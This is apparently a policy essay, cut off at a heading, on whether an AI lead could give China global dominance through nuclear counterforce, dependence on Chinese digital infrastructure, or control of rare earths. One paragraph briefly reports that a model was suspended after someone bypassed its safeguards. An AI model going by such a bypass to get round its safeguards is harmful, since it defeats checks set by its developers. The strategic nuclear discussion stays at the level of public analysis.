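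Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos in three northern desert fields for solid-fuel missiles, and it is adding 30 in the mountains for older liquid-fuel missiles. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the desert silos hold missiles, though Kristensen and colleagues could not find widespread loading in commercial satellite images. China also has six missile submarines with 12 missiles each, and perhaps 20 bombers with a nuclear role. It stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that at most 34 warheads were deployed in January 2026.

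China is also building the radars and satellites it needs to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States and Russia have had this ability for decades.

Zhang attributes the buildup to a change of enemy. China designed its force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and very little of it could reach the United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary and worried that it could destroy most of their missiles and intercept the rest. Building more missiles is a sensible response to that fear, because if an American attack destroyed 95% of China's long-range missiles, a force of 20 would have one left, while a force of 400 would have 20.

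A safer China might also take more risks. An American general has warned that if China moves against Taiwan, it will use its nuclear missiles to threaten the United States (Washington Times, 2026). This is plausible because the limits on coercion apply to both countries, and an American president would have to consider the risk to American cities before intervening. But Kristensen and colleagues note that leaders who feel sure of their arsenal may be less likely to overreact in a crisis.

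A thousand warheads would not let China disarm the United States. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, more than 1,700 of them deployed, according to SIPRI figures in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. It keeps about 400 missiles in 450 silos. Planners commonly assign two warheads to each silo in case one fails, so attacking the silos alone would take 900 of China's 1,000 warheads. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to disarm Russia. More accurate missiles have since reduced the number needed for such an attack, but China would still have far too few.

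### What China would have to destroy

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or stop the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods, for example by destroying most of the weapons and intercepting the rest.

In one respect, China would find it easier to defeat the American nuclear deterrent than the United States would to defeat China's, because the United States has no road-mobile missile launchers. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks that hide in tunnels and forests, but Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways. But AI is well suited to searching satellite images for trucks, so better image analysis would endanger Chinese and Russian forces more than American ones.

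Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a technical study of how either country might disarm the other, suggests that China's best chance would be a surprise attack in peacetime. Silos, airfields and submarine ports don't move, so China would have to search only for the submarines at sea.

**Silos.** China knows where every American silo is, but a missile from China takes about half an hour to arrive, and American satellites would see the launch within moments. The president could fire the silo-based missiles before they were hit. Pimpale finds evidence that US officials have preferred to wait until a nuclear explosion confirms the attack, but China could not rely on them to wait.

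Submarines close to the American coast could reduce the warning to ten minutes or less. But China's six missile submarines are noisy and carry a total of only 72 missiles. Each missile would need to carry six or seven warheads to put even one on each of 450 silos, and outsiders do not know whether China's newest submarine missile carries more than one. Weapons already in orbit would give even less warning. In 2021 China tested a missile that flew around the world before releasing a glider. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a space data centre, but hundreds of them would be hard to keep secret and would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

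**Bombers** are the easiest nuclear forces to destroy in a surprise attack, because in peacetime they sit at a handful of bases. In a crisis, the air force can disperse them and keep crews ready to take off on warning. The president can order bombers into the air more readily than he can launch missiles, because he can call the bombers back.

**Submarines.** The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines and usually keeps eight or nine at sea. They are by far the hardest part of the nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar, and sound bends and scatters in the ocean, where there is also a lot of background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

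AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites shining lasers into the water might also detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect submarines only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow each one continuously. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of drones to track American missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters.

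From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through gaps such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines are much quieter and sail straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific. China would have to start following them near their home ports, where the US Navy is strongest.

China would also have to find all of the submarines. The table shows the odds if ten are at sea and China's chance of destroying each is independent of the others.

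| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

Each submarine's chance of survival might not be independent of the others'. If China had a detection method that worked on either every submarine or none, a 95% chance of success would apply to all ten together, leaving a 5% chance that all ten survived. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and public estimates of a normal load are about 90. Either load is enough to destroy every large city in China.

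China would also have to hit the submarines it found while they were moving. Suppose a submarine travels at 20 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead can sink it from three kilometres away. If China last saw the submarine half an hour before its warheads arrived, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and China would need at least 12 warheads to cover that area. If the sighting was an hour old, it would need at least 45 warheads per submarine, or 450 for ten. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this a severe limit for a country with only about 600 warheads. China could avoid this limit by keeping armed drones close to each submarine, but it would need a great many drones, and the Americans might notice them.

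**Command networks.** The United States uses well over a hundred systems to detect attacks and pass on launch orders, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. The Modern War Institute article puts the number above 250. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would not make those bunkers easier to destroy, but it might help hackers blind the warning systems or delay a launch order.

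Winter-Levy sees hacking as the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, and also the hardest to judge from outside. China would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence, because the Americans might mistake a test on the real networks for the start of an attack. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. Britain gives its submarine commanders a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if its leaders were dead. The United States could likewise let more people order a launch, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, although this would increase the risk of an unauthorised launch.

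**Missile defence.** If China destroyed most American weapons, it would still have to stop the rest. Defences must track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and tell them apart from decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors. After decades of work, the United States has only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55%.

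Suppose one American submarine survived and fired 90 warheads. If China had a 95% chance of stopping each one, an average of four or five would get through, and the chance of stopping all 90 would be about 1%. If China had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be about 40%. A desperate government could also deliver bombs by other means, such as an underwater drone or a ship in a harbour.

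### Pimpale's case: cheap hardware

Pimpale accepts most of these difficulties but argues that they are largely a matter of money. Covering the oceans with sensors or filling the sky with interceptors is physically possible but has been too expensive. He expects AI to automate most engineering and office work by the mid-2030s, which could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country.

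Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, defence becomes cheaper than attack. The leading country could then afford satellites to find submarines, drones to follow them and a large missile defence, all at the same time. Pimpale thinks a superpower's defence budget could cover about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

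He also argues that accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, so a disarming attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Leaders might then find such an attack easier to order.

This is the best technical case that AI could defeat deterrence, but the savings may be smaller than Pimpale needs. In his example, interceptors become 100 times cheaper, and a tenfold saving would only make an interceptor as cheap as the missile. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to show how much of their spending goes to mental work. Research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of that spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A larger saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives one promising example, a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 but contains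 perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

Most interceptors in orbit would also be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile is launched. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop a single North Korean missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles fired together from one place, or roughly what three American submarines carry. The true number would be lower, because American missiles finish their powered flight faster than North Korean ones. The defense would therefore depend on how well the first strike went. A system this large might cope with one surviving submarine, but not with a few hundred missiles launched from silos.

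### Countermeasures and doubt

The United States would respond with countermeasures. Its submarines could release decoys that play recordings of the submarines' noise, and its navy could jam Chinese sensors or feed them false data. AI would help with deception too, for instance by steering drones that imitate a missile submarine. Many countermeasures are cheap and do not require the best AI. Tom Stefanick's study of submarine detection works through a series of such moves and countermoves and, according to Winter-Levy, concludes that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. Forecasting that far ahead is difficult if AI speeds up weapons research as much as Pimpale expects, but Stefanick's conclusion fits the history of submarine detection so far.

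China's leaders would also have to believe that the attack would work. Lalwani imagines an American president being told that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would probably doubt it, and could not test the claim without starting a war. A Chinese leader would have at least as much reason to doubt a report about American submarines, because he has grounds to distrust reports about his own missile silos. In 2024, news reports of an American intelligence assessment said corruption had left some of those silos with lids that did not work properly.

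Suppose China had a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines and a 99% chance of stopping each warhead launched by any that survived. There would still be about a 6% chance that at least one warhead hit China, even if China had also destroyed every silo and bomber. The 99% figures would be guesses about systems that had never been used together.

Some strategists consider perfection unnecessary. They argue that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a government able to limit the damage can make more credible threats. Pimpale adds that an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might accept the loss of a city or two. He may be right about a leader who expected to lose everything otherwise. But a Chinese leader who was already ahead in AI and growing stronger each year would seem to have less reason to take the risk.

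China might hope to win without attacking, by showing the United States that the US nuclear deterrent no longer worked. But to make this threat convincing, China would have to reveal something about how it could find US submarines, which would help the US Navy hide them. Keeping the capability secret would make it more useful in an attack, but China could not then use it to intimidate the United States.

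### How fast AI would have to advance

The outcome depends on whether China could turn an AI lead into working weapons faster than the United States could adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead would take two to five years to build what it needed. If China were only one year ahead, American engineers would have similarly capable AI, and similar savings, well before China had finished. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes for much the same reason that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons gave it to build better ones. The argument is even stronger against a Chinese attempt to disarm the United States, which would start with more warheads and quieter submarines than China.

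A much faster advance could change this. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or months, and kept improving, even a short lead might give one side a chance to disarm the other. Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous advances might be in software. If China suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected, the United States might not know. In 1949, American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust in paper filters, but there is no comparable way to detect a breakthrough in AI.

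To defeat the US nuclear deterrent, China would need thousands of drones, satellites or interceptors as well as software, and the United States would see many of them being built or launched. Armed forces also take time to test new equipment and rewrite their plans.

The United States has been slow to build new nuclear hardware. Its next silo-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over budget, and its next missile submarine is about 17 months late, according to Kristensen and Korda. But it could quickly send more submarines to sea, put bombers on alert, load more warheads onto existing missiles, or announce that it would launch on warning. These steps would make a disarming strike much harder, though some would also make an accidental war more likely.

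On present evidence, a Chinese lead of a few months or a year would almost certainly not be enough to disarm the United States. A lead of several years might be enough if China also had the factories to exploit it and the United States failed to react.

### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Even if China disarmed the United States, it would still face seven other countries with nuclear weapons. Russia has roughly 4,400 usable warheads, and some of its missiles are on trucks. Britain and France keep submarines at sea, and India has a growing arsenal on China's border. Russia might stay out of a war between China and the United States, but China could not safely overrule it on vital matters unless it could disarm Russia too. If China had an independent 60% chance of disarming each of the United States and Russia, it would have a 36% chance of disarming both. The smaller arsenals would be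 easier to destroy, but China would have to destroy them at the same time as the larger ones or give their owners warning.

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some of these, including Japan and Germany, rely on extended deterrence, an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons. This promise is less believable than a threat to avenge an attack on the United States, because a president would have to risk a nuclear attack on American cities to defend an ally. That risk grows with China's arsenal. The American troops in Japan make the promise more convincing, since an invader would have to kill them. Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States and no large American garrison, so a nuclear threat on its behalf would be even less believable. Other countries, such as Brazil, have no American nuclear guarantee.

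Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race but kept its deterrent, it could still defend its territory but would lose the power to police the world. They doubt, for example, that the country could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If China had much better conventional forces, it might therefore win a series of wars in places the United States did not consider vital. Japan and South Korea might respond by building their own nuclear weapons, so China would face more nuclear arsenals.

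China could also make demands too small to justify a nuclear threat, and then make more. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this "salami-slicing" and warns that nobody can know which demand will provoke a war. The danger is lowest when the demands concern trade. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because Chinese companies have taken over its telephone networks or because Beijing has stopped selling it the minerals its factories need.

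## Dependence on Chinese digital infrastructure in the Global South

Chinese companies supply much of the Global South, loosely the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, with telephone networks and increasingly with AI. If those countries came to depend on China, Beijing might get its way there without using military force. This pathway has four steps: a country adopts Chinese technology, replacing it becomes expensive, Beijing gains a threat it can carry out without doing itself too much harm, and the country gives in on something that matters to it. The first step gets the most attention, probably because sales are easy to count.

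### Two kinds of leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country depends on a trading partner if it would lose much more than the partner from an end to their trade. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Nazi Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany could threaten to stop buying Bulgarian goods because it could do so with little harm to its own economy, while Bulgaria would have struggled to find other customers.

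Decades later, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his younger self for stopping there. A small, dependent country thinks constantly about its dependence, while the large one has many other concerns, so the small country may find a way to become less dependent.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a second kind of leverage, which comes from networks. Money and data tend to flow through a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. If a state has legal authority over a hub, and laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey, it can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. Washington could also read internet traffic passing through American companies, but it had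 no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

Huawei equipment in 50 countries is not a hub in this sense. Each network belongs to a local operator and carries mostly local traffic, so Beijing would have to pressure its customers one at a time, as Germany could pressure Bulgaria. A Chinese cloud service that ran the ministries and banks of 50 countries would be much more like a hub. China also has the legal power to use one, since a 2017 law obliges its companies to help the intelligence services.

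Spying through digital infrastructure is easier than cutting off service. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Such information would help Beijing negotiate, but would not let it force anyone to comply. Even the standard definition of weaponized interdependence, given by Drezner (2020) in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, refers only to "a bargaining advantage".

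### What China sells and who pays

Beijing launched the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the technological part of the Belt and Road. Huawei and ZTE sell mobile networks and data centres, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent rent out cloud computing. Several companies sell "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras to police control rooms, often with face recognition. In 2019, CSIS counted 73 Huawei agreements for such systems in 52 countries. Chinese companies started exporting AI models more recently and have barely begun to export AI chips.

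Chinese companies also offer state-backed loans, discounted hardware and training, according to the South African news site TechCentral. The loans are often cheap, but the total is modest. The Kenyan technology site TechTrendsKE puts Chinese finance for African technology projects at more than $7.9 billion between 2005 and 2025, or about $400 million a year.

China has done best in mobile networks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calculates that Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018. In cloud computing for AI, by contrast, Rhodium Group finds Chinese providers "almost completely sidelined" abroad. Alibaba had about 4% of the world market for cloud services of all kinds in 2025, mostly from customers in China.

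Chinese companies may be expanding their digital infrastructure in the Global South. *全球南方AI竞赛升级 中美双路径催生中国云厂商出海红利* (2026), an item on the Chinese finance portal 中财网, cites an unnamed research note that puts investment by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere at over $10 billion. The figure is hard to check, and some of those data centres may be for Chinese companies that want American chips, not for local customers.

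Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. Rhodium Group reports that these efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash, because buyers do not want to lose access to American chips. Washington also makes some trade deals conditional on alignment with its export controls, which implicitly rules out Huawei's chips. Its American AI Export Program brings US companies together to offer chips, data centres and models as one package, with government finance and diplomatic help. The United States therefore currently has a stronger chokepoint in AI than China does.

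China is also competing through diplomacy. In Shanghai in July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which many analysts see as a rival to the US-led Pax Silica (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). Xi promised to provide AI as an "international public good".

### How widely people use Chinese AI

DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). American services are restricted or hard to get in the last three countries. In Africa, Microsoft estimates that people use DeepSeek two to four times as much as in other regions, partly because Huawei has promoted it there. Good figures for Latin America outside Cuba are scarce.

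These are shares of a small number of users. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) found that 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, compared with 27.5% in the Global North. If DeepSeek had a fifth of the users in an average country in the Global South, only about 3% of working-age people there would use it. Microsoft derives its estimates from its own software, and it has a vested interest in AI adoption, as ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) points out.

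Chinese models are more popular with developers. They account for about half of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, up from under 25% a year earlier, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). They also made up 41% of 2025 downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, according to Rhodium Group. Both figures are global, so they include developers in rich countries.

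Support for local languages is part of the appeal of Chinese models. 张 (2026), in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*, describes a Ugandan developer who found that Alibaba's model handled dozens of local languages better than Meta's or Google's. It now helps farmers get weather reports and advice in their own languages. In Southeast Asia, the Chinese company iFLYTEK has built a model for ten languages, including Malay, Vietnamese and Thai, and signed deals in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI firms support local large language model development in emerging markets* (2026). Chinese state media published all three of these articles and would be unlikely to dwell on failures, but the download figures support the general picture.

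### What Beijing could withhold

Some African developers told reporters that using an American model was like renting a house, while using a Chinese one was like owning a home. The comparison is a good one, and it points to a limit on Beijing's leverage, because downloaded models keep working after a dispute and are fairly easy to replace.

American companies have much more control over models they host than developers have over open-weight models that users run themselves. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, when someone bypassed its safeguards and export controls became a factor. After its systems were broken into in July, Hugging Face first tried using American commercial models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and contained the attack. Rhodium Group thinks such episodes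 have made governments and companies warier of depending on American models.

| Chinese product | What Beijing could withhold | When it would hurt | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on local machines | Newer versions | After months, as the model aged | Download another |
| Model hosted by a Chinese company | The whole service | At once | Change provider, often within weeks |
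| Chinese-run cloud | Computing and stored data | At once | Move software and data over months or years |
| Mobile network | Updates, parts and repairs | Gradually | Rebuild over several years |
| AI chips | New chips and software support | Gradually | Buy other chips and adapt software |
| Loans | New money or easier repayment | When the next bill is due | Borrow elsewhere, probably at higher interest |

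Rhodium Group expects Beijing to try to turn the popularity of Chinese models into reliance on Chinese applications, devices, data centres and chips. Some Chinese developers have tightened their licences because free downloads earn them little. If they released their best models only as hosted services, Beijing would gain leverage over the customers who stayed, but the models would lose much of what attracted those customers.

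Carrying out a threat would also cost China sales. Suppose Huawei sells $200 million of equipment a year to the country Beijing wants to punish and $10 billion to similar countries. If the cut-off led those other countries to buy 5% less, Huawei would lose $500 million a year, more than its sales to the punished country. Such threats are therefore most useful when China makes them quietly or when the demand is very important to it.

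A chokepoint can be very effective when the target has no substitute. In 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, and within weeks the company stopped its main operations. ZTE survived because President Trump agreed to a settlement. China then put more effort into making its own chips.

### Do loans and trade change policy?

Researchers have mostly tested the last step with votes in the UN General Assembly, because they are public and frequent. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher et al., 2018) compared Chinese finance for African countries since 2000 with how those countries voted. A country that voted with China 10 percentage points more often received about 86% more Chinese aid. Loans on commercial terms followed business interests more closely. The effect on aid is large, but China is evidently rewarding governments that already side with it, which is different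 from winning over governments that would otherwise have opposed it.

Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) looked for an effect in the other direction, using data on trade between China and countries in Africa and Latin America from 1992 to 2006. The more a country traded with China, the closer its foreign policy positions moved to China's. Scott Kastner (2016) used three narrower tests and found that trade was most clearly linked to whether a country treated China as a market economy in trade disputes. The link was much weaker for positions on Taiwan and Tibet.

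Chinese projects do not seem to improve people's opinion of China much either. Robert Blair, Robert Marty and Philip Roessler compared Africans living near completed Chinese aid projects with those living near planned ones. The completed projects did not make people more favourable to China and may have made them less so.

China's clearest success has been in reducing recognition of Taiwan. The number of governments that recognise Taiwan fell from 22 in 2016 to 12 in early 2024. Honduras switched to Beijing in 2023 after asking Taiwan for much more aid. But the choice between Taipei and Beijing is rarely vital to countries like Honduras, while it is vital to China and Taiwan. Most UN votes are not vital to the countries casting them either, so these studies provide little evidence about the kind of compliance that global dominance requires.

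### Refusal and replacement

The Philippines is a better test because China wanted something the Philippine government regarded as vital. Huawei had supplied much of the equipment in the country's mobile networks, and the state-owned China Telecom held a large stake in one of its three main operators. In 2023 the Philippines still gave American forces access to four more bases. China objected strongly but did not shut down the country's phones, and the Philippines has continued to resist Chinese claims in the South China Sea.

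India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, and has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Costa Rica adopted rules in 2023 that excluded Huawei from its 5G networks too. Most African governments have ignored American pressure to do the same, because Huawei's equipment is cheap and already in use.

Removing Chinese equipment is expensive but possible. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected this to cost up to £2 billion, about 0.1% of a year's national income, and to delay 5G by two to three years. Small American phone companies needed about $5 billion to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress did not provide the full amount until December 2024.

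Poorer countries would find it harder to replace Chinese equipment. Even a quarter of Britain's bill for doing so would be about 0.5% of Kenya's national income. But operators already replace much of their equipment every decade or so, and a government that expects problems can buy from another supplier next time.

### Kenya

Kenya buys digital infrastructure from both Chinese and Western suppliers. Huawei built a data centre for the government at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of China lent 1.225 billion yuan for the data centre and related projects at 2% interest, with no repayment of principal for seven years, according to the research group AidData. The terms are so generous that AidData treats more than half of the loan as equivalent to a gift. M-Pesa, the mobile payment system that most Kenyan adults use, also runs on Huawei technology.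 Safaricom, which operates M-Pesa, chose both Huawei and Finland's Nokia for its 5G network.

The main American project in Kenya, a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, has missed its target of opening by May 2026. Talks broke down when the government could not commit to paying for as much capacity each year as the companies wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* also cites a lack of electricity and reports that the Treasury withheld its approval. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, says the project is still alive, Lusige (2026) reports in *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*.

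*China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026) attributes such failures to non-Chinese investors having to worry about balance sheets and elections. A Chinese state bank can accept a low return that Microsoft's shareholders may not. But China would struggle with Kenya's electricity shortage too. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's flagship AI system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power.

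Kenyan developers use Chinese models because they are cheap and run on the few chips available locally. The entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted one to search about a million legal documents for roughly $25,000, and estimated that an American commercial model could have cost over $1 million.

If Beijing withdrew technical support to make Kenya end its military cooperation with the United States, Simons could keep using his model. The government could run the Konza data centre for some time without Huawei's help, though faults would accumulate. M-Pesa is the most worrying case because shops and employers across the country rely on it. But it would not stop working the same day, and Safaricom has moved the system before, from servers in Germany to a Huawei platform in Nairobi in 2015. Kenya also owes China roughly $5 billion, which it would be less able to repay if its payment system failed.

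Kenya would probably try to delay and look for other suppliers. It might well concede something smaller, such as a contract or a public statement. John Tanui, the senior official at its technology ministry, says African countries want to use both American and Chinese technology, and having both makes it easier to refuse either.

### What a large AI lead would add

Chinese models now have close substitutes, usually better American ones, but a large Chinese lead would leave them without any. It would also speed up their adoption worldwide, if Anthropic is right that model quality is a primary driver of adoption.

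A country that loses access to Chinese AI loses only the difference between that AI and the next best. If the Chinese service raised the country's output by 10% and an American one would raise it by 9%, a cut-off would cost 1% of output plus the trouble of switching. If the American service would raise output by only 3%, the cost would be 7%. The loss would last until other countries caught up. If that took six months, it would total 3.5% of a year's output, comparable to a bad recession. If it took five years, it would total 35%, and many governments would concede a great deal to avoid that.

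The sanctions on Iran give a rough idea of how much states can extract from a country that depends on systems they control. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, and American and European sanctions stopped much of the country's oil trade. Iran's economy shrank sharply. In 2015 Iran made a major concession by accepting strict limits on its nuclear programme, but it kept its missiles, its foreign allies and its government. The states that applied this pressure controlled the world's main currencies and a far larger share of the world economy than China does.

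To use its lead this way, China would have to keep its best models closed, run them for foreign customers and have enough chips for both domestic and foreign demand. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, but a shortage of advanced memory might keep the number of finished chips well below that. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to autumn 2025. If China led in models but not in compute, it would be unable to meet its own needs and also supply dozens of countries.

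### Would many dependent states add up to dominance?

If two-thirds of the UN's 193 members voted as China wished, China could pass any resolution in the General Assembly. But most of those resolutions are not binding, and the United States, Britain and France can each veto binding decisions in the Security Council. Dependent states would also bring China little wealth. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, has more than a billion people but produces only about 2% of the world's output. Kenyan dependence on Huawei gives China no hold over great powers such as India or the United States.

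China would also have trouble using all its leverage at once. If it demanded vital concessions from 50 governments, they would have a common reason to look for other suppliers, and Washington would have a reason to subsidise the switch. If it pressed them one at a time, the other governments would learn from each case that they could be next.

Dependent states could still help China a good deal by staying neutral. A government that relies on Chinese loans and networks might stay out of sanctions, turn away American forces or let Chinese warships refuel. These concessions are much easier to ask for than obedience, and they would weaken a coalition against China and extend the Chinese navy's reach. China could directly coerce the richest members of such a coalition only if it controlled something they could not buy elsewhere.

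## Export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals

China controls the supply of several materials that rich countries cannot quickly buy elsewhere. The best known are the rare earths, a family of 17 metals. China is also the leading producer of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

A chokepoint gives a state leverage under four conditions. Supply must be concentrated, or customers will buy elsewhere. Customers must have no quick substitute. The state must lose little by carrying out its threat. It must also be able to exempt friendly countries, because a cut-off that hurts all customers gives them all a reason to resist.

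Withholding minerals costs China far less than withholding Huawei's networks would. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), reports that the United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. Its companion, *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), puts American imports of germanium metal and dioxide at $66 million. Even if all of this had come from China, a ban would have cost Chinese companies about $81 million a year in sales.

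China can also favour friendly countries, because exporters of controlled minerals need a licence from its Ministry of Commerce. In 2025 China banned germanium sales to the United States, while Russia took 28% of Chinese germanium exports. But friendly countries can resell what they buy, so the controls become easier to evade as China exempts more countries.

### What the materials do

Magnets account for about 95% of the money spent on rare earths, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The strongest magnets combine the rare earth neodymium with iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them working when they get hot. They are used in electric car and robot motors, wind turbines, and the steering systems of missiles. They are also used in data centres' hard disks and cooling fans, and in chipmaking machines,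 where they help position silicon wafers precisely.

Chips made with gallium handle high frequencies and power better than silicon chips do. Radar and telephone networks use them, and Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many military applications. The main processors in AI data centres are silicon, so a gallium shortage would harm radar and power electronics more directly than it would harm AI. Germanium goes into fibre-optic glass, night-vision lenses and solar cells for satellites. Yttrium, a rare earth, protects parts in jet engines and chipmaking equipment.

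Chipmakers are secretive about their processes, so outsiders struggle to work out which missing element would stop a factory. Eiki Tagami of Tokyo's Institute of Geoeconomics makes this point in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?* (Solís and Tagami), citing tungsten, which has many uses in chipmaking but rarely comes up in discussions of chip security.

### Why refining and magnets matter more than mining

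Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically alike that separating them takes a long series of steps. Other factories then turn the separated oxides into metal, alloys and finally magnets. China's share of world output is larger at the later stages.

| Stage | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining of magnet rare earths (2024) | 60% |
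| Refining of magnet rare earths (2024) | 91% |
| Permanent magnets (2024) | 94% |
| Primary gallium (2025) | 99% |

The rare earth figures come from the IEA and the gallium figure from the USGS. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) shows that China's share of mineral reserves is much smaller than its share of production, so geology does not explain these figures. In 2005 China made only about half of the world's magnets. It has since benefited from large factories, cheap energy and plenty of domestic customers. According to the IEA, refineries elsewhere cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

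A new mine does not end a country's dependence on China if its ore still has to be processed there. According to the IEA, existing and planned mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refineries outside China could process fewer than 40,000 tonnes, and metal and magnet plants only about 18,000.

Producers recover gallium mainly while processing bauxite for aluminium, so a higher gallium price does little to increase mining. But Schnebele estimates that idle plants in Germany, Kazakhstan and a few other countries outside China could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States uses.

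### The controls from 2010 to 2026

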